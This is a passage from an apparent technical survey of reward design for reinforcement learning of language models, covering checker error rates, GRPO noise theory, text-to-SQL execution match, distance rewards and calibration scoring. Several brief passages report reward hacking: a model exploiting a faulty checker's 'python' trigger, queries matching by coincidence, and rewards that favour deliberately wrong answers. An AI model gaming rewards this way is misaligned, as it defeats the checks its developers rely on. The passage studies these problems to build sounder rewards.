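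Models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so error rates on real outputs are a better guide to training. Gupta and Joshi collected several of these rates. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. In a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

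*TinyV* (2025) reported that 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. One of them differed from the reference answer only in the spaces in "f(x) = 2 x", and another only in whether infinity had a plus sign.

These errors also tend to affect whole groups of rollouts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight rollouts for the same prompt, although this may partly reflect how hard the prompt is. If the reference has an unusual form, the checker may reject all eight rollouts even if most are right, and the model then learns nothing from that prompt.

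### What the errors do to learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the effect on GRPO for random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Let FN be the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and FP the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Everything then turns on one number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = 1 − FP − FN

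A correct answer gets an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one gets FP, so the difference is J = 1 − FN − FP. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average difference in advantage is J/σ.

If 40 of 100 rollouts are correct and the checker has FN = 25% and FP = 10%, it accepts 30 correct rollouts and 6 wrong ones. The mean reward is then 0.36 and the standard deviation is √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48. Correct rollouts receive 0.75 on average and wrong ones 0.10. The difference, J, is 0.65, and dividing it by the standard deviation gives 1.35. A perfect checker would give 2.04, so this checker's errors reduce the learning signal by about a third. The table adds two worse checkers for the same rollouts.

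| FN | FP | J | Average advantage of correct over wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.04 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | −0.2 | −0.41 |

At J = 0, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the model learns nothing about correctness. Below 0, wrong answers earn more reward on average, and training makes them more common. Rad and colleagues confirmed this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors added to the rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Both checkers in the MATH-500 test are well above zero, with a J of about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model.

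A model can learn at different speeds from two checkers with the same J, because σ differs. Suppose only 10% of the rollouts for a hard prompt are correct. A checker with FN = 30% and no false positives gives an average difference in advantage of 2.74 between correct and wrong rollouts, while one with FP = 30% and no false negatives gives 1.45. False positives reduce the difference more because there are nine wrong answers for every correct one. On an easy prompt with 90% correct rollouts, the two figures swap. The Python experiment started with a weak model. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

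False negatives matter more late in training. Rad and colleagues show that the model's remaining error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/t if there are any, where t is the training time. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then means multiplying the training time by about ten instead of about three. *From Accuracy to Robustness* adds that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as models get stronger, which makes the problem worse.

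### Does noise lower the final accuracy?

Rad and colleagues conclude in *Rate or Fate?* that, as long as J is above 0, random errors slow learning but don't change the model's final accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the errors lower final accuracy. The results differ mainly because *Rate or Fate?* leaves the KL penalty out of its basic analysis. With the penalty, training stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model. Noise weakens the pull of the reward, so training stops closer to the starting model.

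The loss depends heavily on the penalty's strength, β. If the model initially solves a prompt 20% of the time and the error rates are 25% and 10%, as above, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final success rate of about 78% at β = 0.5. With clean rewards, it would approach 100%. At β = 0.1, the loss is too small to measure. Many training runs use an even weaker penalty or none, so in practice a limited training budget probably matters more, because a model that learns a third more slowly will be behind when the run ends.

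Experimental results vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2) lowered a Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The formula therefore predicts the direction of learning better than how much noise a given model can tolerate.

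The theory's weakest assumption is that the errors are random. A string rule always scores the same output the same way, so a model can learn which outputs trigger an error. For false negatives this is often harmless, since the model learns the notation the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to put their answers in a box, and one that began answering in Chinese because the checker wrongly rejected English.

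False positives are much more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly accepted outputs that contained the trigger word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. J can be close to 1 at the start of such a run because few outputs contain the trigger, but it collapses as training makes the trigger common. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

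### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows FP and FN, a simple formula removes the bias. Let r be the reward from the checker:

corrected reward = (r − FP) / J

With FN = 25% and FP = 10%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.38 and a rejected one gets −0.15. On average, a correct answer then gets 0.75 × 1.38 − 0.25 × 0.15 = 1 and a wrong one gets 0, as with a perfect checker. Dividing by J also magnifies random variation, so the corrected reward is very noisy when J is small.

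Applying this formula to the rewards has no effect, because shifting or rescaling rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply their correction after the normalisation. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data. Correcting for these errors improved results by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code over the same reward models uncorrected. Part of the gain may come from their unusual choice to leave out clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points.

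For rule-based checkers, another method needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model. It added 1.2 to 2.8 points. TinyV instead lets a small model overrule the rules when they reject an answer, and it gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per step. TinyV's approach seems better for most designers because it corrects individual verdicts and doesn't assume that errors are random. But the small model can introduce false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV does not report how many. Cleaning up spaces and punctuation adds almost no overhead and should come first.

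### Comparing what programs do: text-to-SQL

A reward function can compare two programs by running both and checking whether the results match, since comparing their text or algebra is of little use. In text-to-SQL, for example, the model receives a question about a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The reward function runs this query and the reference query on the same database and compares the tables they return, which is called execution match. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), many of the strongest systems now rely on reinforcement learning with such rewards.

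Researchers disagree about whether execution match should be the whole reward, and *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions. Snowflake's Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 relies on execution match and avoids further reward terms, which its developers associate with unstable training. Reasoning-SQL uses a weighted sum of execution match and four partial rewards: one for choosing the right tables and columns, one for sharing short sequences of words with the reference, one for valid syntax, and one based on a language model's judgement. The partial rewards are meant to give the model being trained something to learn from on complex queries.

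Scores on BIRD, a benchmark built on 95 real databases, don't show whether Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 or Reasoning-SQL has the better reward, because the two systems started from different models. On the development set, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 scores 68.9% with 7 billion parameters and 70.1% with 14 billion, while Reasoning-SQL scores 64.0% and 65.3%. The smaller Arctic model started from OmniSQL-7B, which already scored 63.9% after supervised training on SQL. The smaller Reasoning-SQL model started from a general coding model that scores only 52.3%, even with a vote over eight samples. It therefore gained about 12 points, against 5 for Arctic, but comparing gains is also inconclusive because the weaker model had more room to improve.

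*TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Its model receives no description of the database and must explore it, state which tables and columns it needs, and then write the query. With a reward based on execution, which gave 0.2 to a query that ran but returned the wrong result, the model reached 60.9% on BIRD. Adding a reward for naming the right tables and columns lowered accuracy to 58.7%. The same extra reward raised accuracy to 64.5% when the team computed a separate advantage for it and applied that advantage only to the tokens up to the point where the model named the tables and columns. When the two rewards were combined, a model that explored well and then wrote a bad query received some credit for the query too.

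The extra reward also worked best when the model received it only for a correct query, as in the 64.5% run. When the model received it whether or not the query was correct, accuracy fell to 52.7% and the model spent more turns exploring. Weighting the separate advantage too heavily had a similar effect, with accuracy of 54.2%.

Partial rewards helped in a different set-up, *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). During training, the model can write up to four versions of its query, and after each failed one it gets hints about which clauses are wrong. Part of the reward measures how much closer the last query is to the reference than the first was, in structure and in wording. The model scored 64.3% on BIRD with the full reward, 61.6% without the structural part and 62.1% without the wording part. A correct result earned 2 points on the first attempt and half as much with each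 further attempt, down to 0.25 on the fourth. The improvement in similarity could earn up to 1 point, which is less than the reward for a correct first attempt but more than the reward for a correct third or fourth.

Together, these experiments support starting with execution match. Partial rewards can help a model that rarely succeeds, but simply adding them to the total reward can make things worse.

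### When equal results are not enough

Execution match has false positives. Suppose the question is how many orders a shop received in 2023, and the database contains only orders from 2023. A query that counts all orders returns the right number, although it would be wrong if the database included orders from other years. Test-suite accuracy, a stricter measure, runs the predicted and reference queries on several versions of the database to expose such coincidences.

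Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training can make the problem worse. They reproduced SQL-R1, another system that relies on execution match, starting from the same coding model as their own system. On the development set of Spider, a second benchmark, training raised accuracy on the original databases from 79.7% to 81.8% but lowered test-suite accuracy from 73.8% to 67.6%. One would expect this if the model had learned queries that match by coincidence. Training does not always have this effect, since their reproduction of a similar system, SQL-Trail, improved on both measures.

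Comparing the two result tables can also introduce errors. *DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual method converts each result to a set, which discards duplicates and row order. A query therefore passes even if it returns Ann twice when the correct result lists her once, or returns a ranking in the wrong order. The method also rejects a correct table if its columns are in a different order.

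An alternative, robust execution match, tries to pair up the columns of the two tables by content. It counts duplicates, and it checks row order only if the reference query contains ORDER BY, SQL's sorting instruction. The results count as equal only if everything matches. This rule is still imperfect because a reference query may sort its rows even when the question doesn't require it.

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each method and tested both models under both:

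| Comparison used as the reward | Score under usual match | Score under robust match |
|---|---|---|
| Usual match | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| Robust match | 69.6% | 66.7% |

The model trained with the usual match often failed on questions that required removing duplicates or sorting, and its reward did not penalise those mistakes. Training with the stricter comparison raised the score by 3 points under the robust match and by 0.4 points under the usual match. The 0.4-point gain is too small to mean much, but it shows that the stricter reward did not lower the score on the standard benchmark.

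Wrong reference queries are also common in text-to-SQL. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample in which 62% of the examples had annotation errors. To find such errors, Chen and colleagues took 466 training questions that a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had failed in all 32 attempts, checked them by hand, and corrected 384 annotation errors.

### Errors that never change the reward

Some mistakes leave the result unchanged on every database that the reward function uses. Nair and colleagues give the example of a query that counts female students but also joins (combines) the student table with two tables that it doesn't need. The count is right and the reward is 1, but the query is slower than necessary and may break when someone changes the database. The paper defines how strongly a reward R responds to a type of error e:

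RES(R, e) = | average R with the error − average R without it |

If Reward Error Sensitivity (RES) is 0, queries with the error receive the same average advantage as queries without it, so training does not systematically discourage the error. The error rate can still change by chance, or because the error tends to occur together with something that affects the reward.

To test this, Nair and colleagues simulated GRPO with an artificial policy consisting of two numbers, the probability of a wrong filter condition (initially 0.3) and the probability of a bad join (initially 0.2). When bad joins never affected the result, their rate was still 0.20 after 2,000 training steps with execution match, while the rate of wrong conditions had fallen to 0.004. When 30% of bad joins changed the result, their rate fell to 0.054 after 500 steps. A reward that also penalised both errors directly reduced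 it to 0.021, or to 0.033 when the error detectors were unreliable.

The simulation illustrates the theorem but adds little evidence about real models. Its two errors are independent by design, but a language model that learns to write better conditions may also change how it writes joins. The paper's data on real errors come from four systems that prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet and involve no reinforcement learning. In those systems, a detector flagged unnecessarily complicated joins in 5% to 12% of queries, and many of the flagged queries returned the right result. We don't know how often such errors survive actual training.

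Nair and colleagues propose adding automatic checks for these errors to the reward. Checks that use only the database take about 30 milliseconds per query and find 45% to 60% of the errors in meaning. For 400,000 queries, they would raise reward computation time from 5.5 to 8.9 hours, while adding checks by a language model would raise it to 64 hours. Execution match keeps at least half of the total weight, so a false alarm can never cause a correct query to rank below an incorrect one.

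GRPO weakens that safeguard because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight queries in a group are correct, and a false alarm lowers one reward from 1 to 0.75. That query gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of correct queries, so the detectors' mistakes influence training more. Skipping the division would keep the penalty at its intended size.

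## Scoring numbers, probabilities, points and boxes by distance

Unlike an equality check, a distance can reflect how close a number, probability, click or box is to the right answer. The choice of distance affects how heavily the reward penalises a miss, and it also determines which answer the model learns to give when it is unsure.

### Which answer each metric favours

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so when a model cannot tell which of several values is true, training pushes it towards the answer with the highest expected reward. An answer's expected reward is its average reward over the possible true values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model reads a blurred price tag, and the price is 10, 20 or 30 dollars with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The table gives the expected reward for four answers, with the best in bold.

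| Reward | Answer 10 | Answer 19 | Answer 20 | Answer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | **0.40** | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Negative absolute error | −9.0 | −7.2 | **−7.0** | −11.0 |
| Negative squared error | −150 | **−69** | −70 | −190 |
| max(0, 1 − d/10) | **0.40** | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| max(0, 1 − d/30) | 0.70 | 0.76 | **0.77** | 0.63 |

The best guess is the most probable value under exact match, the median under absolute error and the mean under squared error. The mean here is 19, which is certainly not the price. Guessing 19 makes sense if the main aim is to avoid large misses, but it is useless to someone who has to pay the exact amount.

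The clipped score max(0, 1 − d/T) behaves like exact match at T = 10, where a neighbouring price earns nothing, and like absolute error at T = 30. The favoured answer switches from 10 to 20 as T rises past about 13.3. With the exponential reward exp(−d/T), the switch happens at about 9.1, so the two functions favour different answers at T = 10. A designer who widens T to give a weak model some signal may also change the answer a good model gives.

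GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this slightly. Under exact match, Bay and Yearick's formula for large groups implies that the best policy for the price tag answers 10 in only 80% of rollouts, and 20 and 30 in 10% each. The division gives rare successes such large advantages that the less likely prices are worth occasionally trying.

### Probabilities and proper scoring rules

When the output is itself a probability, an unsuitable distance teaches false certainty. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The reward 1 − |p − outcome| looks reasonable, but its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4p, which keeps rising until p reaches 1. The Brier reward, 1 − (p − outcome)², peaks at 0.7:

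| Stated probability p | Expected absolute reward | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The reason is the same as for the price tag. An outcome that is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest has a median of 1 and a mean of 0.7.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score, (p − outcome)², is proper, where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 0 or 1. If the true probability is π, the expected score is π(1 − π) + (p − π)². The forecaster can't influence the first term, and the second is zero only at p = π. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. A reward based on a proper rule can use a random outcome as its reference, because honest probabilities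 score best over many forecasts.

The same rules can teach a model to state how sure it is of an answer. A binary correctness reward gives as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had the model state a confidence q after each answer and used this reward, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

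R = c − (q − c)²

A fully confident answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If an answer has a chance π of being right, stating a confidence of π maximizes the expected reward, which is then π². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the expected reward is higher for the answer more likely to be right.

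The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn of this problem in two earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score also fails, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for being correct. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. The honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right exceeds about 65%. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, and other bounded proper rules also work if correctness has enough weight.

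The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, once on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and once on 15,000 mathematics problems. Two thirds of the HotpotQA examples lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Calibration error here means the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten confidence bands.

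| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

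The Brier term barely reduced accuracy on the training tasks, and on other datasets accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Calibration improved everywhere, although a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error only to 0.34, so the reward produced most of the gain. A separate classifier that predicts whether an answer is right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and equally well on mathematics, but it requires training and running a second large model.

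### Absolute, relative and scaled errors

For ordinary numbers, the basic choices are the absolute error |a − a\*| and the relative error |a − a\*|/|a\*|, where a is the answer and a\* the reference. Absolute error suits quantities on one scale, such as temperatures. If some references are near 5 and others near 5 million, no single T suits both, so relative error is the obvious alternative.

Relative error favours low guesses when the model is unsure, because a positive guess can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount. On the price tag, the expected relative error is 0.35 for an answer of 10, 0.50 for 20 and 0.95 for 30. The difference between the logarithms of the two numbers avoids this bias, because it treats half the true value and twice the true value as equally bad. It favours the median again, but only works for positive numbers. Relative error is also undefined when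 the reference is 0, and a common fix is to divide by the larger of |a\*| and 1.

Sometimes the task has a natural scale for measuring error. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train a model to read values from charts, and they score each reading by dividing its error by the range of the axis. An error of 5 therefore lowers the reward much more on an axis from 0 to 10 than on one from 0 to 1,000.

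A designer who knows the distance between any two possible tokens may not need reinforcement learning at all. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds the distance into supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give the reference token a probability of 1. The paper's method adds a second target, which gives each candidate token v a probability proportional to exp(−d(v, reference)/τ). If the reference digit is 5, d is the squared difference and τ is 1, this target gives about 56% to the digit 5, 21% each to 4 and 6, and 1% each to 3 and 7. The target is the exact solution to a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is −d and a bonus of strength τ encourages varied outputs, so it can be computed without sampling rollouts.

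Chung and colleagues fine-tuned Phi3V, a model that reads images and text, to draw boxes around objects that a phrase describes. The distance target raised accuracy on all eight test sets, by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points. A control that gave number tokens the same extra weight without using distances gained at most 0.2 points and lost up to 1.0, which suggests that the gains came from the distances. However, the method compares tokens one position at a time. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, 199 differs from 200 in every digit, even though the numbers are 1 apart. A reward computed on the complete number avoids this problem.

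### Distances between points and between boxes

The usual choice for points is the straight-line distance d = √(Δx² + Δy²), where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical errors. A distance in pixels means little without a scale. When a model marks points on a chart, Dong and colleagues give it a reward of max(0, 1 − d/T), where T is a quarter of the image's diagonal. On an image of 800 by 600 pixels, T is 250, so a point 50 pixels from its target scores 0.8.

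For boxes, IoU (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) works well when the boxes overlap but is 0 whenever they don't. Suppose the reference box runs from (100, 100) to (200, 200). A box from (210, 100) to (310, 200) misses it by 10 pixels, and one from (700, 100) to (800, 200) misses it by 500. Both score 0, so the closer box gets no more reward than the farther one, and if all eight boxes in a group miss, their rewards have zero variance.

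Generalised IoU adds a penalty for empty space. Let C be the area of the smallest box that encloses both boxes, and U the area that they cover together:

GIoU = IoU − (C − U)/C

For the near miss, C is 210 × 100 = 21,000 and U is 20,000, so the score is −0.05. For the far miss, C is 70,000 and the score is −0.71. Another option is to subtract a centre-distance term, the squared distance between the two centres divided by the squared diagonal of the enclosing box. Here are the three scores for five predicted boxes:

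| Predicted box | IoU | Generalised IoU | IoU minus centre-distance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (110, 100) to (210, 200) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| (210, 100) to (310, 200) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| (700, 100) to (800, 200) | 0 | −0.71 | −0.72 |
| (125, 125) to (175, 175) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (100, 100) to (150, 150) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The last two boxes are small ones inside the reference, one in the middle and one in a corner. Generalised IoU gives them the same score because the enclosing box is the reference itself and contains no empty space. Adding the centre-distance term gives the middle box a higher score.

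Ranking misses by distance helps only if a nearer miss is a better attempt. That is likely when the model has identified the right object but placed the box badly. If it has boxed the wrong dog, the distance between the two dogs doesn't measure how well it interpreted the request, so rewarding nearness adds noise.

Strong models may not need the extra terms, because few of their groups consist only of misses. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) started from a model whose boxes already had an IoU of at least 0.5 on 79.6% of test images. They trained it to revise its box twice, with a reward equal to the IoU of the last box plus up to 0.1 for valid formatting. An earlier reward, with 15 adjustable parameters and six components that included terms for improvement and convergence, made training unstable, partly because the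 components cancelled one another out. Training with the simpler reward was stable and raised the accuracy of the last box from 64.0% to 73.9%. The model's first box was still more accurate, at 79.4%, so the revisions were not worthwhile even with a stable reward.

IoU also treats two kinds of error alike that a task may need to separate. When a model crops an image to look at a detail, including some background does little harm, but cutting off the detail defeats the purpose. Dong and colleagues score crops with

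2·TP / (2·TP + 0.1·FP + FN)

where TP is the area that the crop shares with the target, FP the surplus area of the crop and FN the part of the target that it misses. A crop that contains the whole target but has ten times its area scores 0.69. A crop of the target's size that covers only half of it scores 0.65. IoU reverses that order, with 0.10 for the generous crop and 0.33 for the half miss. Under uncertainty, the modified score favours a crop large enough to cover every likely position, which is what the task calls for. Lowering the weight on surplus area from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 42.9% to 46.3% on VisualProbe, a test of finding small details in large images.

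### Clicking on interface elements

Models that operate computers have to click on the element that an instruction describes, such as a "Save" button. A click works anywhere on the button and fails even one pixel outside it, so the true criterion is binary. Many systems use this criterion as the reward. Others add a distance term, for two reasons.

*UI-AGILE* (2025) argues that a hit-or-miss reward teaches the model where an element's edges are rather than where its centre is, because a click on the edge gets the same reward as one in the middle. The paper instead uses a reward of 0 outside the element and 1 + exp(−C·d²) inside, where d is the normalised distance from the centre and C is a constant. Its argument slightly overstates the problem, because clicks vary from rollout to rollout. A model that aims at the edge will often miss, so a hit-or-miss reward already favours aiming further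 in. That incentive weakens as the clicks become more consistent.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, are more concerned with misses. They give a reward everywhere on the screen, using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve around the element's centre:

R(point) = exp(−½ · [(Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²])

Here σx is half the element's width and σy half its height, so a large panel tolerates larger errors than a small icon. The model outputs a box, whose centre serves as the click. A second term, the coverage reward, measures how much a bell curve fitted to the predicted box overlaps with the one for the element. For a button 80 pixels wide, with a predicted box of the same size shifted to the right, the rewards are:

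| Horizontal error | Hit-or-miss | Gaussian point reward | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 39 pixels (just inside) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 80 pixels | 0 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 160 pixels | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |

These smooth curves help GRPO by ranking the misses, since it only compares rollouts and never calculates a gradient of the reward. Tang and colleagues say the curves provide smooth gradients across the whole screen, but the point reward is practically zero two button widths away, so it can't usefully rank misses at long range. The coverage reward reaches twice as far.

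On ScreenSpot-v2, a test with mobile, desktop and web screenshots, the version with both terms did best:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian point and coverage rewards | 93.3% |
| Gaussian point reward only | 92.1% |
| Coverage reward only | 90.2% |
| Gaussian rewards, but 0 outside the element | 88.4% |
| Gaussian rewards with one fixed width for all elements | 87.8% |
| Hit-or-miss | 87.4% |
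| Binary reward for IoU above 0.5 | 85.8% |

The gap of 5.9 points between the Gaussian rewards and hit-or-miss probably overstates the benefit. The same paper lists the untrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 88.8%, above every hit-or-miss run, so hit-or-miss training apparently made the model worse. It doesn't generally do that, since UI-R1-3B, which also trained with a hit-or-miss reward, reached 85.4%, compared with 80.9% for an untrained general model of the same size. Either the hit-or-miss runs went badly for some other reason, or the 88.8% comes from a more favourable test set-up. The Gaussian rewards gained 4.5 points over the untrained model. The fixed-width reward was graded everywhere and still did no better than the untrained model, so the scale of the distance mattered about as much as having a distance at all.

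The Gaussian reward can also favour a click that is sure to fail. Suppose two equally wide buttons touch, and the model gives each the same probability of being the right one. The expected point reward is (1 + exp(−2))/2 = 0.57 at the centre of either button and exp(−½) = 0.61 on the border between them, so the best policy is to click the border. Hit-or-miss and the *UI-AGILE* reward both favour clicking inside one button. The problem disappears if one button is clearly more likely, or, for the point reward, if there is enough space between the buttons.

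*GUI-C²* (2026) combines the two approaches by asking the model for a click and a box separately. It scores the click by whether it lands on the element and how far off it is, scores the box by IoU, and adds a term for format. Since the click has its own reward, the box can help the model locate the element without deciding where it clicks.

### Three comparisons of graded and binary rewards

Dong and colleagues also trained a model to draw points and lines with a binary reward, which required the mark to be within 10 pixels of its target. The model called the point-marking tool 0.23 times per sample with this reward and 0.643 times with the graded one. Accuracy on ChartQA-Pro, a set of questions about charts, rose much less, from 37.9% to 39.1%. The graded reward gave partial credit, and it also accepted marks much further from the target, up to 250 pixels away on an 800-by-600 image. A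 binary reward with a tolerance of 100 pixels, for example, might have increased tool use just as much, but nobody tested one.

The advantage of grading was smaller still in *VisualQuality-R1* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), where a model rates the visual quality of photographs from 1 to 5. The reward compares images in pairs instead of measuring the distance to a human score. It converts the difference between the model's ratings into a probability q that the first image is better, then gives √q if people preferred the first image and √(1 − q) if they preferred the second. Averaged over eight test sets, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.777, against 0.772 with a binary version of the reward, a difference too small to show which is better. The square root is also not a proper scoring rule. If the first image really has a 70% chance of being preferred, the q that maximizes the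 expected reward is about 0.84. That does little harm when only the ranking matters, but it makes the reward a poor choice for forecasts.

In Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation*, the binary version won clearly. The model answers questions such as which part of a dog would be wet after playing in the water. It outputs a box and two points, from which another model produces an exact outline. It also writes a caption for the object, and an extra reward checks whether the caption fits the object better than it fits the whole image. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture, gives the caption a score S₁ for the object and S₂ for the whole image. The team tried three versions of the extra reward and measured the average IoU of the outlines on ReasonSeg, a benchmark for this task:

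| Extra reward | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 57.7 |
| S₁ − S₂ | 61.3 | 57.6 |
| S₁ · max(0, S₁ − S₂) | 62.6 | 58.4 |
| 1 if S₁ > S₂, otherwise 0 | 63.1 | 60.8 |

On three further test sets, the plain difference did worse than no extra reward at all, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to numerical noise and changes of scale in the graded versions. Noise is plausible, since a slightly higher CLIP score can reflect word choice, and GRPO magnifies such differences when the other rewards tie. But scale alone could explain the result. The paper's formula limits S₁ and S₂ to at most 1, yet the paper reports averages of about 25.5 and 22.6, presumably after multiplying by 100. If the reward used the original values, the difference was around 0.03 and could rarely outweigh the other rewards, each worth 1. If it used the multiplied values, the difference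 was around 3 and may have outweighed them. A fair test would have put all three versions on the same scale.

This result provides little evidence about distances between boxes, because the box and point rewards were binary in every run. The only graded quantity was how well a caption matched a picture. A CLIP score is an indirect estimate of whether the model has focused on the right object, so small differences in it deserve less trust than small differences in the distance from a drawn point to its target, which measures the error directly.

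### Does a close answer in mathematics mean nearly correct reasoning?

Partial credit for numerical closeness makes sense when a model estimates a length from a picture, because the goal is a small error. It makes less sense for a mathematics problem, even when a wrong answer is close to the right one. The number is only the end product of the reasoning, and a small mistake in the reasoning can produce a large error in the answer.

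Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, give such credit. A wrong numerical answer a earns a proximity score of

1 / (1 + |a − a\*| / max(|a\*|, 1))

and an output without a readable number earns 0. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pens and gives away 20 pens, leaving 160. A model that forgets to subtract the 20 answers 180 and scores 0.89, which seems fair. A model that adds 12 and 15 instead of multiplying gets 7, and still scores 0.51. A model that does everything right but writes an extra zero at the end answers 1,600 and scores only 0.10. The formula is also very generous. Any answer that is off by 100% scores 0.5, so a model can earn at least that on every problem by answering 0.

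The weights limit the damage because the proximity score counts for at most 0.10, while a correct answer earns at least 0.30. Removing the partial credit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 69.8% to 66.3%, averaged over five runs. This was the largest drop from removing any single component, and it was much larger than the variation between runs.

To some extent, the credit rewarded the model for finishing with a plausible number, as a format reward would, and it may have worked for that reason rather than because it rewarded closeness. The formula gives more than 0.1 to any number that is off by less than 900%, yet only about 12% of the wrong outputs scored above 0.1. Most wrong outputs must therefore have contained no readable number or an absurdly large one. Giving the same small credit to every readable wrong answer would show how much closeness adds,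 but Jha and Kumar did not run that comparison.

The result may not carry over to GRPO either. *CADENCE* is a distillation method, in which a small model learns mainly by matching a larger one token by token. The reward sets how strongly the small model also imitates each of its own outputs, so training always reinforces a close but wrong answer to some degree. Under GRPO, the same answer would score below average in a group with several correct answers, and training would make it less likely. Training would make it more likely only in groups where most answers are worse, and on a hard problem, a lucky guess in such a group can be mistaken for progress.

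## Scoring sets, sequences and structured actions

Many outputs, such as a list of files, a series of steps, a page of text or a command with several settings, have multiple parts. The designer has to decide which part of the output to compare with which part of the reference, and how much to penalize missing or extra parts.

### Missing and extra items in a set

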